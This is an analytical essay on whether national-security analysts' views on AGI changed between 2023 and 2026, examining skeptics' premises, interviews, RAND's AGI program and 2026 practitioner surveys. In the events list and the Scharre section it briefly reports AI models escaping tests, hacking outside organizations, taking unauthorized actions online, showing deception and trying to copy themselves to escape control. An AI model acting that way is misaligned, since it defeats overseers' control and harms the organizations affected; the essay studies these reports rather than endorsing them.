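# How AI developments from 2023 to 2026 changed national-security analysts' views on AGI

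## What skeptical security analysts believed in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Computer scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone can build it, and when. People who study war, intelligence and diplomacy joined the debate late, and in 2023 most of them still treated AGI as speculation. By 2026 RAND, an American research organization that has worked on national security since the 1940s, had a center devoted to AGI, and most security practitioners in one survey expected it by 2032.

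The large changes in AI from 2023 to 2026 may have changed security analysts' minds, but apparent signs of a shift can have other explanations. A think tank can open an AI center because funders want one, and a survey can reach people who were never skeptical. Finding out whether the skeptics changed their views requires knowing what they believed in 2023, in enough detail to check each belief separately.

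### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes enough to reverse a forecast. JASON, a panel of independent scientists that advises the Pentagon, took AGI to mean a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose, according to a January 2017 summary of its report by the Federation of American Scientists. That definition concerns intention more than ability. *Are AI existential risks real*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank Brookings, used "generally intelligent" for systems that match or surpass human intelligence. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain.

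Human-level AI is different from superintelligence, or ASI, which far surpasses humans in nearly all domains. An analyst might expect that within five years a machine will do most office work as well as a person, and still consider superintelligence science fiction. That analyst expects AGI soon if the term means human-level performance, but rejects the idea if the term means superintelligence, as it does in Zweibelson's usage.

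A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that letting a model use more computing power on those steps brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. In 2023, the main way to improve a model was instead to train a bigger one on more data.

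An AI agent plans and carries out many actions toward a goal with little human input. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the same review, describes such a system as adapting over several steps with uncertain outcomes and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, doing things on the web or handing tasks to other agents.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can then use and modify the model without restriction. For security analysts, this means neither the developer nor its government can take the model back once a rival has a copy.

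A crux is a question on which a person's overall view depends. Forecasting researchers use the word in two slightly different ways. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026; LLM stands for large language model) defines a crux as a premise about the world whose reversal would most change a particular forecast. *CruxBench* (2026) defines it as a sub-question whose answer would make forecasters who disagree about the final outcome more likely to agree. Its example is nuclear safety in 2050, which nobody can observe yet, though anybody can count power plants and accidents in the meantime. AGI poses the same difficulty, and a question about it can be a crux in one sense but not the other. News about AI may change a skeptic's view a lot without bringing it close to the view of people who expect AGI in two years.

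A security analyst studies defense, intelligence or foreign policy at a think tank, a university or a government body. A security practitioner is an official, officer or adviser who works or has worked on national security. Many people have been both. "Skeptic" is the most ambiguous term because it can mean someone who doubts that AGI is near, that it would give any state a decisive advantage over its rivals, or that it is a useful basis for policy. A skeptic may hold one of these doubts or all of them.

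### The events in order

The developments that might have changed a skeptic's mind are few enough to list.

- November 2022 and March 2023: OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then GPT-4, a much stronger model.
- September to December 2024: OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, and announced results from its successor, o3.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that unsettled assumptions about how far China lagged behind the United States.
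- 2025 and 2026: companies brought out agents that worked for longer and longer stretches without help. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have gone well past that since.
- July and August 2026: OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. On 30 July, a little over a week later, Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic had found them by going back through 141,006 test runs. It said that the models were pursuing the task they had received and no goal of their own, and that a mix-up with its testing contractor had left them with internet access that their instructions denied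 they had. On 7 August Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported on a British evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online.

Anyone writing in 2023 had seen only the first item.

### How strategists used to treat the subject

Experts dismissed AGI well before ChatGPT. In a January 2017 report to the Pentagon, the JASON panel distinguished AI, which performs particular tasks, from AGI, and found that the rapid recent progress in AI had no counterpart in AGI. Many existing weapons systems had some autonomy, but in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the panel said they were "in no sense a step–not even a small step" toward the autonomy of a system that sets its own goals. JASON thought the word "autonomy" misled people because it covered both free will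 and the ability to follow a complicated rule. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported two more of the panel's judgments, that fears of an existential threat were at best "uninformed" and that human-like AI was "at most a small part" of what mattered to the defense mission.

JASON's sharp distinction between task-specific and general AI was reasonable in 2017, when a system that translated text could not also recognize faces. ChatGPT made that distinction much harder to draw, because a single model could write code, summarize a treaty and plan a dinner. A skeptic in 2023 could give up the distinction and still accept all of JASON's other criticism, which had held up better. The panel had warned that neural networks fail in ways people have little intuition for, and that the field had not worked systematically on reliability or resistance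 to attack.

Writing with hindsight in an article published on 12 February 2026, Ben Zweibelson recalled that until recently "pragmatic strategists, military experts, and foreign policy wonks could chortle and snort" while somebody showed the AI futurists out, and that policymakers rolled their eyes. He sorted opinion into three "tribes": "doomers", who expect catastrophe; "groomers", who think careful management can bring about a paradise; and "boomers", who deny that AI will become more than a useful technology under human control. By his reckoning, the boomers dominated until some point in the previous five years, and in 2026 they were fewer but still "a powerful and popular group".

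It is unclear how far to trust Zweibelson's account. He believes that AGI will arrive within a decade and overturn the theory of war, and his article is a call to action. He doesn't name any of the strategists who snorted. His one figure for past disbelief is that 41 percent answered "never" when asked when AI would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but that poll was of AI experts and doesn't show what military people thought. The account is good evidence that a person could laugh at AGI among strategists without embarrassment, but little evidence of how many did.

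Zweibelson's boomer category also combines people who are skeptical about different things. Some expect AI to run out of data or hit diminishing returns. Others believe that technology changes the character of war but not its nature, a view they could still hold if AGI arrived. Testing what skeptics believed requires an analyst who recorded each of their reasons separately.

### O'Shaughnessy's five premises

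*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), published on 14 September 2023, six months after GPT-4, criticized the belief that AI would soon surpass humans across "virtually all domains." Matt O'Shaughnessy was then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and had a technical background in machine learning, so the article's skepticism cannot be attributed to ignorance of how the systems work. The article is about superintelligence, but its argument also applies to AGI, because O'Shaughnessy also doubted that current methods could ever reproduce the full breadth of human intelligence. It does not address whether AGI would be decisive for the state that had it.

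The argument comes down to five premises. The numbering is not O'Shaughnessy's.

1. Recent progress is a trend that may stop. More data and more computing power had produced better systems, and people expected still more to produce better ones again. O'Shaughnessy granted that language models had stunned even experts and that incremental improvements were almost certain to continue. But machine learning has a history of short-lived trends, and nothing guaranteed this one. The evidence that it might be tiring was a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training of the next model might not begin for "some time". O'Shaughnessy inferred that progress at the same pace would need new technical breakthroughs, at a minimum. That is a lot to hang on the remark, since a company can put off a training run because it is short of chips or busy with its last product.

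2. The rising cost of data and computing will slow it. Developers might use up the high-quality text on the internet. They had already struck deals with the largest cloud-computing providers and changed their business models in order to pour hundreds of millions more dollars into training, and O'Shaughnessy expected costs on that path to be hard to sustain, especially if investors lost their enthusiasm.

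3. Current methods are unreliable and need new breakthroughs. The AI of 2023 worked by reproducing statistical relationships in enormous amounts of data. It made up basic facts, gave erratic answers to simple prompts and could not cope with unfamiliar events. More research of the same sort would help a little at a time, but many computer scientists, O'Shaughnessy reported, thought that provable reliability would take a new paradigm, and the search for one might never succeed. Impressive results on some tasks did not promise general ability either. Self-driving cars had swallowed massive investments without paying off, and leadership or emotional intelligence would be harder still.

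4. AI's effects are gradual, and people direct them. O'Shaughnessy put generative AI at the end of a decades-long growth in the role of data and mathematics, in line with word processors, search engines and social media. Behind the celebrated discoveries "by AI" stood scientists who had recast an old problem in a form that the software could handle. The policy problems were old acquaintances too: software that predicts crime hotspots repeats the known flaws of predictive policing.

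5. Attention to superintelligence diverts resources and justifies costly policies. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading developers, and these covered only models more powerful than any then in existence. Products already going to market largely escaped, while many companies were laying off the teams that dealt with such products' harms. Belief in an imminent superintelligence could also tip officials toward harsher limits on China's access to chips than the benefits warranted, or toward government licenses for training advanced models, which small firms and open-source developers would find hard to get.

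O'Shaughnessy, writing at a foreign-policy think tank, had a further objection to the fifth premise: urgency about superintelligence turns AI into a national-security issue. Security officials would then end up in charge of it, and it would move into places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil-rights groups and poorer countries have little or no voice.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, shared O'Shaughnessy's skepticism. That December, Omaar addressed a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios." In the written version, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Omaar called it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God. Because Omaar's field was technology policy, the statement is limited evidence of what defense or intelligence specialists thought.

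### Which premises concern facts and which concern policy

The first three premises are factual claims about the technology, so events can count for or against them, though some are easier to test than others. The second is the easiest, because we can check whether money and data ran short. The first is nearly impossible to refute, because it is only the claim that the trend *may* stop, which is still true after three more years of progress, though less interesting.

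The third premise is ambiguous about what counts as a breakthrough, which matters for everything after 2024. If reasoning models count as a new breakthrough, O'Shaughnessy was right that the field needed one, but the premise no longer gives a good reason to expect a long wait, because one arrived within about a year. If they count as more of the same, existing methods went further than the premise allowed. A skeptic can plausibly claim under either description that the original position has survived, so the way to tell whether a skeptic's view has changed is to look at what they now expect to happen.

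The fourth premise is also factual, but it concerns society, specifically who makes the decisions and how fast offices, laboratories and armies adopt a new tool. A higher test score has no bearing on it, but an agent that works for a day without a person does, at least on the point about human direction. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test also bears on that point, though it is a more awkward example.

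The fifth is mostly a judgment about policy. Whether officials neglected privacy or labor while they talked about superintelligence is a factual question. The rest concerns tradeoffs, which people can weigh differently even if they agree on every fact about AI.

A skeptic can therefore give up one premise and keep others. Someone persuaded by the reasoning models that progress will continue must give up the first premise and perhaps the third, but may still think that armies will take twenty years to make use of that progress. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may still think that licensing is a bad law. But the premises are not wholly independent. O'Shaughnessy's case against burdensome measures depends on the danger being "speculative", because a policy that addresses only a hypothetical danger has drawbacks and hardly any benefit. If the danger stops being hypothetical, the balance of benefits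 and drawbacks changes. The complaint about who gets a say does not depend on timing.

A 2025 Brookings commentary is an example of the partial position. It accepts that AI is moving toward general intelligence and that measures to protect human safety will become necessary. It also welcomes policymakers' turn away from existential risk for now, because resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. It therefore keeps the fifth premise almost word for word but drops much of the doubt in the first three.

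O'Shaughnessy compares the future existence of superintelligence to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, since neither can be proven or disproven in advance. But governments spend heavily on preparing for an invasion that may never come, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing little about superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy's reply is that leaders are far worse equipped to judge claims about AI, which reach them through media and investors who gain from hype. That is a fair point about 2023, but it is also a reason for governments to hire people who can judge such claims, which is different from paying the subject less attention.

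### Security voices that were already worried

Political leaders were already discussing superintelligence by the time O'Shaughnessy wrote. The article mentions British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, President Biden, congressional hearings and a meeting of the UN Security Council. Alarm about AI was also common among security professionals in 2023, but it usually didn't involve AGI.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified before a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out. He had served on the National Security Council staff and directed the intelligence community's advanced research agency. His written testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), warned of new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons, for all of which the country was "currently unprepared". Matheny argued that AI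 was especially difficult for governments because private companies drive it, it moves faster than official reform, the expertise is in industry, and it lacks the signatures that intelligence agencies use to tell malicious use from benign. The testimony does not use the term AGI. Yet Matheny asked Congress to consider a regulatory framework for AI and a requirement to track where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. These proposals resemble the measures that O'Shaughnessy feared talk of superintelligence would bring about, but Matheny based them on concerns about pathogens and malware.

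The National Intelligence University (2023), which teaches American intelligence officers, similarly told the agencies to reckon with "the significant risk of perverse AI-driven outcomes" before they made full use of AI. It said the biggest danger was the agencies' own claims to understand the technology. This warning applies even to AI without human-level abilities.

RAND began an initiative on AGI in December 2023, but its researchers disagreed about the danger. *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a RAND newsletter of 12 March 2024, described a recent panel of five of them, and The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported the views of four panelists. Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not think that AI currently posed an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to humanity's past resilience. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought that AI did threaten humanity's future.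 Boudreaux feared incremental harms, rather than a sudden event, that would wear down the institutions people depend on, and he compared them with climate change: "a slow-moving catastrophe". He shared O'Shaughnessy's view that AI changes society gradually, but drew the opposite conclusion about how worried to be.

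## How a change of view can be shown, and what a 2026 survey found

The clearest way to show that people have changed their minds is to compare their answers to the same question on two dates. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a large group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at forecasting) how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale ran up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute asked them again in April and May 2026.

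The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for the 264 people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants ended within one level of where they started. Another 15 percent rose by more than a level and 11 percent fell by more than a level, so a fair number of people came to expect less of AI even though the averages rose.

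Security analysts seem to have no such record. They write essays and testimony, mostly without numbers, so readers must infer whether anyone's views changed.

### Five things that look alike

A growing pile of think-tank reports about AGI could mean any of the following.

- An analyst changed a belief, for instance from "AGI is decades away" to "AGI may be here by 2030".
- An analyst began to pay attention to AGI without changing any belief about it.
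- An institution opened a program on AGI.
- People who took AGI seriously replaced people who didn't.
- An author assumed AGI in order to work out what would follow from it.

Only a changed belief shows that a skeptic has moved, and everything else on the list can happen without one.

A growing number of security publications on AGI shows that attention has grown, but not that belief has, because the count includes skeptical work. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025), who studies technology and war, wrote that excitement about AGI was "white hot, and that makes me suspicious". The Center Square's commentary *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praised the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan.

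The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is harder to classify. It argues that nobody knows whether AGI is possible, and that policymakers should take precautions anyway. O'Shaughnessy was similarly uncertain in 2023 but wanted officials to spend less time on the subject, so the policy conclusions differ. But someone who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance in 2023 could have written the entire 2025 article without changing that estimate.

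An institution's publications and events are a poor guide to what its people believe, because they disagree with one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, lists both of those commentaries among its publications, and has since published *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), a report that assumes AGI for the sake of analysis. The Federation of American Scientists, whose 2017 summary passed on JASON's dismissal of AGI, held a forum in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 about the risks of increasingly capable AI, including AGI. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), which describes the forum, is good evidence that AGI had become a respectable subject for a meeting in the Capitol. It isn't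 evidence that anyone at the federation had changed their mind, because the 2017 summary reported JASON's opinion and the federation did not hold the 2025 forum alone.

Funding can also lead directly to writing on AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND's AGI initiative and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors may have written for it because they believe in AGI or just because the invitation interested them.

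Replacement is the hardest of these to see from outside. In an office of ten analysts, two might expect AGI within a decade. If three of the skeptics retire and three people who expect AGI replace them, half the office now expects it, although nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) makes the same point about published forecasts, and therefore follows individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their AGI dates later over the course of 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. All three are AI forecasters who already took AGI seriously, so their changes aren't evidence about skeptics in the security world, but they show what a documented change looks like and that it can reverse within months.

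Authors can assume AGI for planning purposes without expecting it, just as armies plan for many wars they don't expect. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers should compare strategies before they know which path AI will take, because nobody can know that for certain, though its title sounds like a prediction. Zweibelson does expect AGI within a decade, and he wrote a scenario in which an American AGI takes total control of US national security on 27 May 2030. The dates in a scenario don't show whether its author believes it, so the only safe guide is what the author says outside the scenario.

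### Two people with statements on both sides of 2024

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, is now executive vice president of CNAS. He gave long interviews at both ends of the period. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, from early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, he said that AI systems "lack the general purpose intelligence that humans have". He still expected AI to change economies and armies as deeply as industrialization had, though he called this a hypothesis. He thought finding the best ways to use a technology mattered more than inventing it first, and pointed out that the United States invented the airplane but had no meaningful advantage from it by the Second World War.

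Scharre's second interview, with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit concerned about AI, came out in December 2025 (CNAS, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War*, 2025). He made his main point in almost the same words as before: "what matters most is not actually getting the technology first". He thought it might take several decades for war to become too fast for people to control. He estimated that the American military was five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, "maybe more like 10", so a one-year lead over China in the technology, he said, "means nothing".

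Scharre did sound different on some subjects. In 2023 he said that without advanced chips China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability", but in 2025 he expected both countries to have "roughly the same level of AI technology". This is the closest either interview comes to showing a changed belief, and it concerns China's position more than AGI. The change is also partly one of emphasis, because he had already called the playing field level in 2023 and still saw a massive American advantage in computing power in 2025. In 2025 he also talked about language models that try to copy themselves to escape control. He said they weren't yet good enough at software engineering to succeed but would improve, on a timeline he did not know. This may have been a new worry, or an old one that the first interviewer had no reason to bring up.

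Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first two organizations for putting AI into military use. In his 2023 *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, he told a Senate forum that AI had the potential to rival the agrarian and industrial revolutions. In October 2025, in the Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters Here*, he called the reality of AI "far less cinematic and far more useful". According to a reader's comment under Marcus's newsletter post *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Shanahan responded to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he qualified the remark. In September 2026, he co-signed a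 foreword warning that experts could not agree whether a loss of control over AI "would even be visible before it mattered".

These statements answer four different questions, and a person could hold all four views at the same time. They therefore don't show that he grew more worried, though they sound a little that way when read in order.

These statements don't show either man moving from doubt about AGI to belief in it. Two people are also a very small sample, and both had built careers on military AI before ChatGPT existed, so neither was the kind of strategist who laughed at the futurists. There is little evidence that named security analysts went from doubting AGI to believing in it.

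### The 2026 survey of practitioners

The foreword that Shanahan signed is to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on what the national-security community believes about AI. IST sent 350 invitations, first through professional networks and then through respondents' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. The survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150.

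Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors of the National Security Council. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, as saying that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

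The survey defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like systems as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. The main estimates are below. Percentages are shares of the people who answered each question, sometimes far fewer than 111.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 63 percent said by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035 |
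| When will AGI-like systems give way to ASI-like ones? | Median 2038, with a median gap of about five years; 81 percent said within ten years of AGI; 20 people said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39 percent confident, 39 percent skeptical, 5 percent very confident |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent; 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more |
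| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more; most gave lower figures |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1 percent |
| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35 percent said below 1 percent; 26 percent said 5 percent or more; 24 percent were too uncertain to say |

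The AGI dates are central guesses. Each respondent named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AGI, and someone counts as expecting AGI "by 2032" if their 50 percent year was 2032 or earlier. They may still think there is a fair chance that AGI will take until 2050. Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent year later than their 50 percent year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept these respondents' 50 percent years and dropped the other two. These respondents, at least, were probably unfamiliar with this form of forecasting, so a difference of a year or two should not be given much weight.

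Twenty people, at least 18 percent of those who answered, said that AGI would never lead to superintelligence. Someone can hold that view and still expect AGI. If the 2038 median for superintelligence leaves these twenty out, the median for the whole group would be later.

The question about control is vague in a way that affects the answers. Someone who pictures a single AI agent slipping out of a test might reasonably say 75 percent. Someone who pictures humanity permanently unable to switch AI off might say 10. Answers did cluster at the high and low ends, which is what different readings of the question would produce, although plain disagreement would produce it too. The figures for catastrophe point toward the looser reading. They cover a longer period and are still much lower, so most respondents must think that AI could operate outside human control without killing millions. At the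 launch, as Mauro reports, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". A median of 33 percent means that the typical respondent thought it would probably not happen. (The survey closed days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, so that news cannot explain the answers.)

IST also compared each respondent's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk that person would accept. The foreword reports that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their own limit, but the comparison covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45 percent put the risk above their limit and 16 percent put it in the same range. Together they are about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey. Many of the others had declined to name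 a limit.

Respondents ranked threats to national security in roughly the same order as Matheny did in 2023. Seventy-two percent put hostile use of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. People gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third place with security flaws in AI systems, at 39 percent each. Asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how people set it up, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible. As a group, the respondents expected AGI by 2032 but still seemed to worry mainly about what other people would do with AI.

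Some of O'Shaughnessy's 2023 objections also appear in the survey's written answers. Respondents called language models "highly unreliable", and many thought making things up was inherent to them. One complained that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. The survey does not link these comments to respondents' AGI forecasts, so they may come from the people who expect AGI late. But with 80 percent expecting AGI by 2035, and wide agreement that current models are error-prone, some respondents must agree with O'Shaughnessy that the systems are unreliable without concluding that AGI is far off.

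### What the survey can say about change

The 2026 survey had no earlier wave, so it shows what respondents thought that year but not whether their views had changed. Its median answer of 2032 could come from people who would have said 2060 in 2023, or from people who would have given the same answer then.

The survey's closest thing to direct evidence of changed belief is in its written comments. Several respondents said that their own forecasts had shortened, even over recent months, because capabilities were arriving faster and control felt less assured. These are first-hand reports of belief, but they are weak evidence because "several" is not a count, nobody had recorded the earlier forecasts, and people tend to remember their past views as tidier than they were. A shorter forecast also doesn't show that someone used to be a skeptic, since a person who moved from 2034 to 2030 took AGI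 seriously at both times.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents who wrote about what the security community gets wrong agreed almost universally that it underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that the national-security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". If they are right, most of their colleagues had not changed their minds by the summer of 2026. They may be wrong, since specialists tend to think that everyone else neglects their subject. Either way, the respondents saw themselves as different from the rest of the profession, so their forecasts may not be typical of it.

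A minority rejected AGI as a basis for policy. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote, and another argued that the military could improve its capabilities without deciding how likely AGI was. Others accused AI companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this minority vocal but do not say how large it was. Some of these skeptics may well have given an early date when the survey asked for one, so the fact that 63 percent expect AGI by 2032 does not show that all of them want policy to revolve around it.

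### Who answered and who didn't

IST used a convenience sample, inviting people it could reach who knew the field. All of them were based in the United States. More than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably has too many people who consider AI an important issue. The foreword is less careful, describing the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who is invited.

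How far the missing answers could matter is a matter of arithmetic. If all 111 respondents answered the AGI question, 63 percent of them is about 70 people. Another 239 people received an invitation and did not complete the survey. Let *q* be the share of those 239 who would have said AGI by 2032. Then the share among everyone invited is

(70 + 239*q*) / 350.

The share is 20 percent if none of the people who did not take part expected AGI by 2032 (*q* = 0) and 88 percent if all of them did (*q* = 1). The true figure for everyone IST invited could be anywhere in that range, which is slightly wider if fewer than 111 answered the question. For a majority of the invited group to expect AGI by 2032, at least 44 percent of those who did not take part would have to expect it.

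Both extremes are very unlikely, but 25 percent and 44 percent are both quite possible. People who think AGI is a fantasy have less reason to spend most of an hour on a survey about AI, which would make *q* low. But some officials avoid surveys because they are busy or their work is secret, and they may be the ones who have seen the most capable systems. These bounds apply only to the 350 people on IST's list, not to the wider profession, most of whose members never received an invitation.

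The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. In October 2025 it also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says that the report's authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and staff at the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions and helped write the report, so there is no particular reason to doubt the numbers. The sponsor is more likely to have affected who took part. The public announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, could also have had that effect. It includes the words "As we move toward artificial general intelligence (AGI)", which IST wrote before asking anyone whether that was happening. Skeptics who read it could have expected the survey to assume that AGI was coming, and may have been less willing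 to take part.

### A stricter definition

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system. The Metaculus question sets a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which repeated the question about AI's effect on society, also asked its panel about AGI. It overlapped with the first twelve days of IST's survey, so a change in the news accounts for little of the difference between their results. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running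 the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The question further required more than half of the panel to agree that such a system existed, and panel members forecast when that would happen.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

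Those dates are too early as overall estimates because they assume that AGI arrives this century, and the typical expert sees a 20 percent chance that it does not. Once that chance is included, an overall probability of 50 percent corresponds to a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The typical expert would therefore think AGI more likely than not to exist by roughly 2057. This date is only a guide, because the calculation combines medians from two questions and assumes a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The IST median was 2032, about 25 years earlier, although both surveys took place in the same spring and staff of the same institute were involved in both.

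Much of the gap could come from the definitions. A system that did the work of an average professional in every office job, at ten times the cost of a person, would arguably have human-level intelligence in all domains, so an IST respondent could count it as AGI. It would fail the stricter test on both skill and price. The word "every" also matters, because a single occupation that resists automation, say one in which clients insist on a trusted human adviser, can delay the date by years. A retired general could therefore answer 2032 to IST and 2050 to the other panel without contradiction.

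The respondents also differed. The institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists and people chosen for their forecasting record, while IST found its respondents through security networks. Nobody asked the same group about both definitions, so there is no way to tell how much of the 25-year difference is due to the definitions and how much to the respondents.

The panel's forecast on a shorter-term question is a reason not to assume that the later date is more realistic. The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that an AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open and more than seven months of the year remained, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's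 Mythos model.

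## New programs on AGI at think tanks and in government

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The first reasoning model came out nine months after the launch and DeepSeek-R1 thirteen months after, so neither could have prompted it.

Jim Mitre heads the RAND division that houses the work, and Joel Predd, a senior engineer, directs what is now the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. It is unclear when the initiative became a center. A RAND report from late 2025 already credits the center, but the page for *The Geopolitics of AGI*, a February 2026 webinar (Mitre and Predd, 2026), still calls the work an initiative. According to RAND, the same division has centers on China, American grand strategy and AI security, so AGI is now one of several standing subjects.

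### The argument for starting

Mitre and Predd set out the founding argument in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They grant that timelines and technical methods are uncertain but accept AI that equals or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility". They write that assuming otherwise would run an "unacceptable risk of being intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

A person can support research on AGI without believing that AGI is near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being unprepared for AGI would cost the United States $1 trillion, and that good research would reduce the loss by 1 percent, or $10 billion. A $10 million research program would then be worth funding if the chance of AGI were greater than one in a thousand. Most skeptics in 2023 would have put the chance at least that high.

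The argument gets weaker as policies get more expensive. With the same invented numbers, a policy that does the same amount of good is justified at $1 billion only if the chance of AGI is at least 10 percent, and at $5 billion only if it is at least 50 percent. So the founding argument easily supports a research center, but supports export controls or a licensing law only if someone also defends a forecast. O'Shaughnessy's complaint in 2023 was mostly about expensive measures of that kind. He also worried about the demands on officials' attention, which these numbers leave out.

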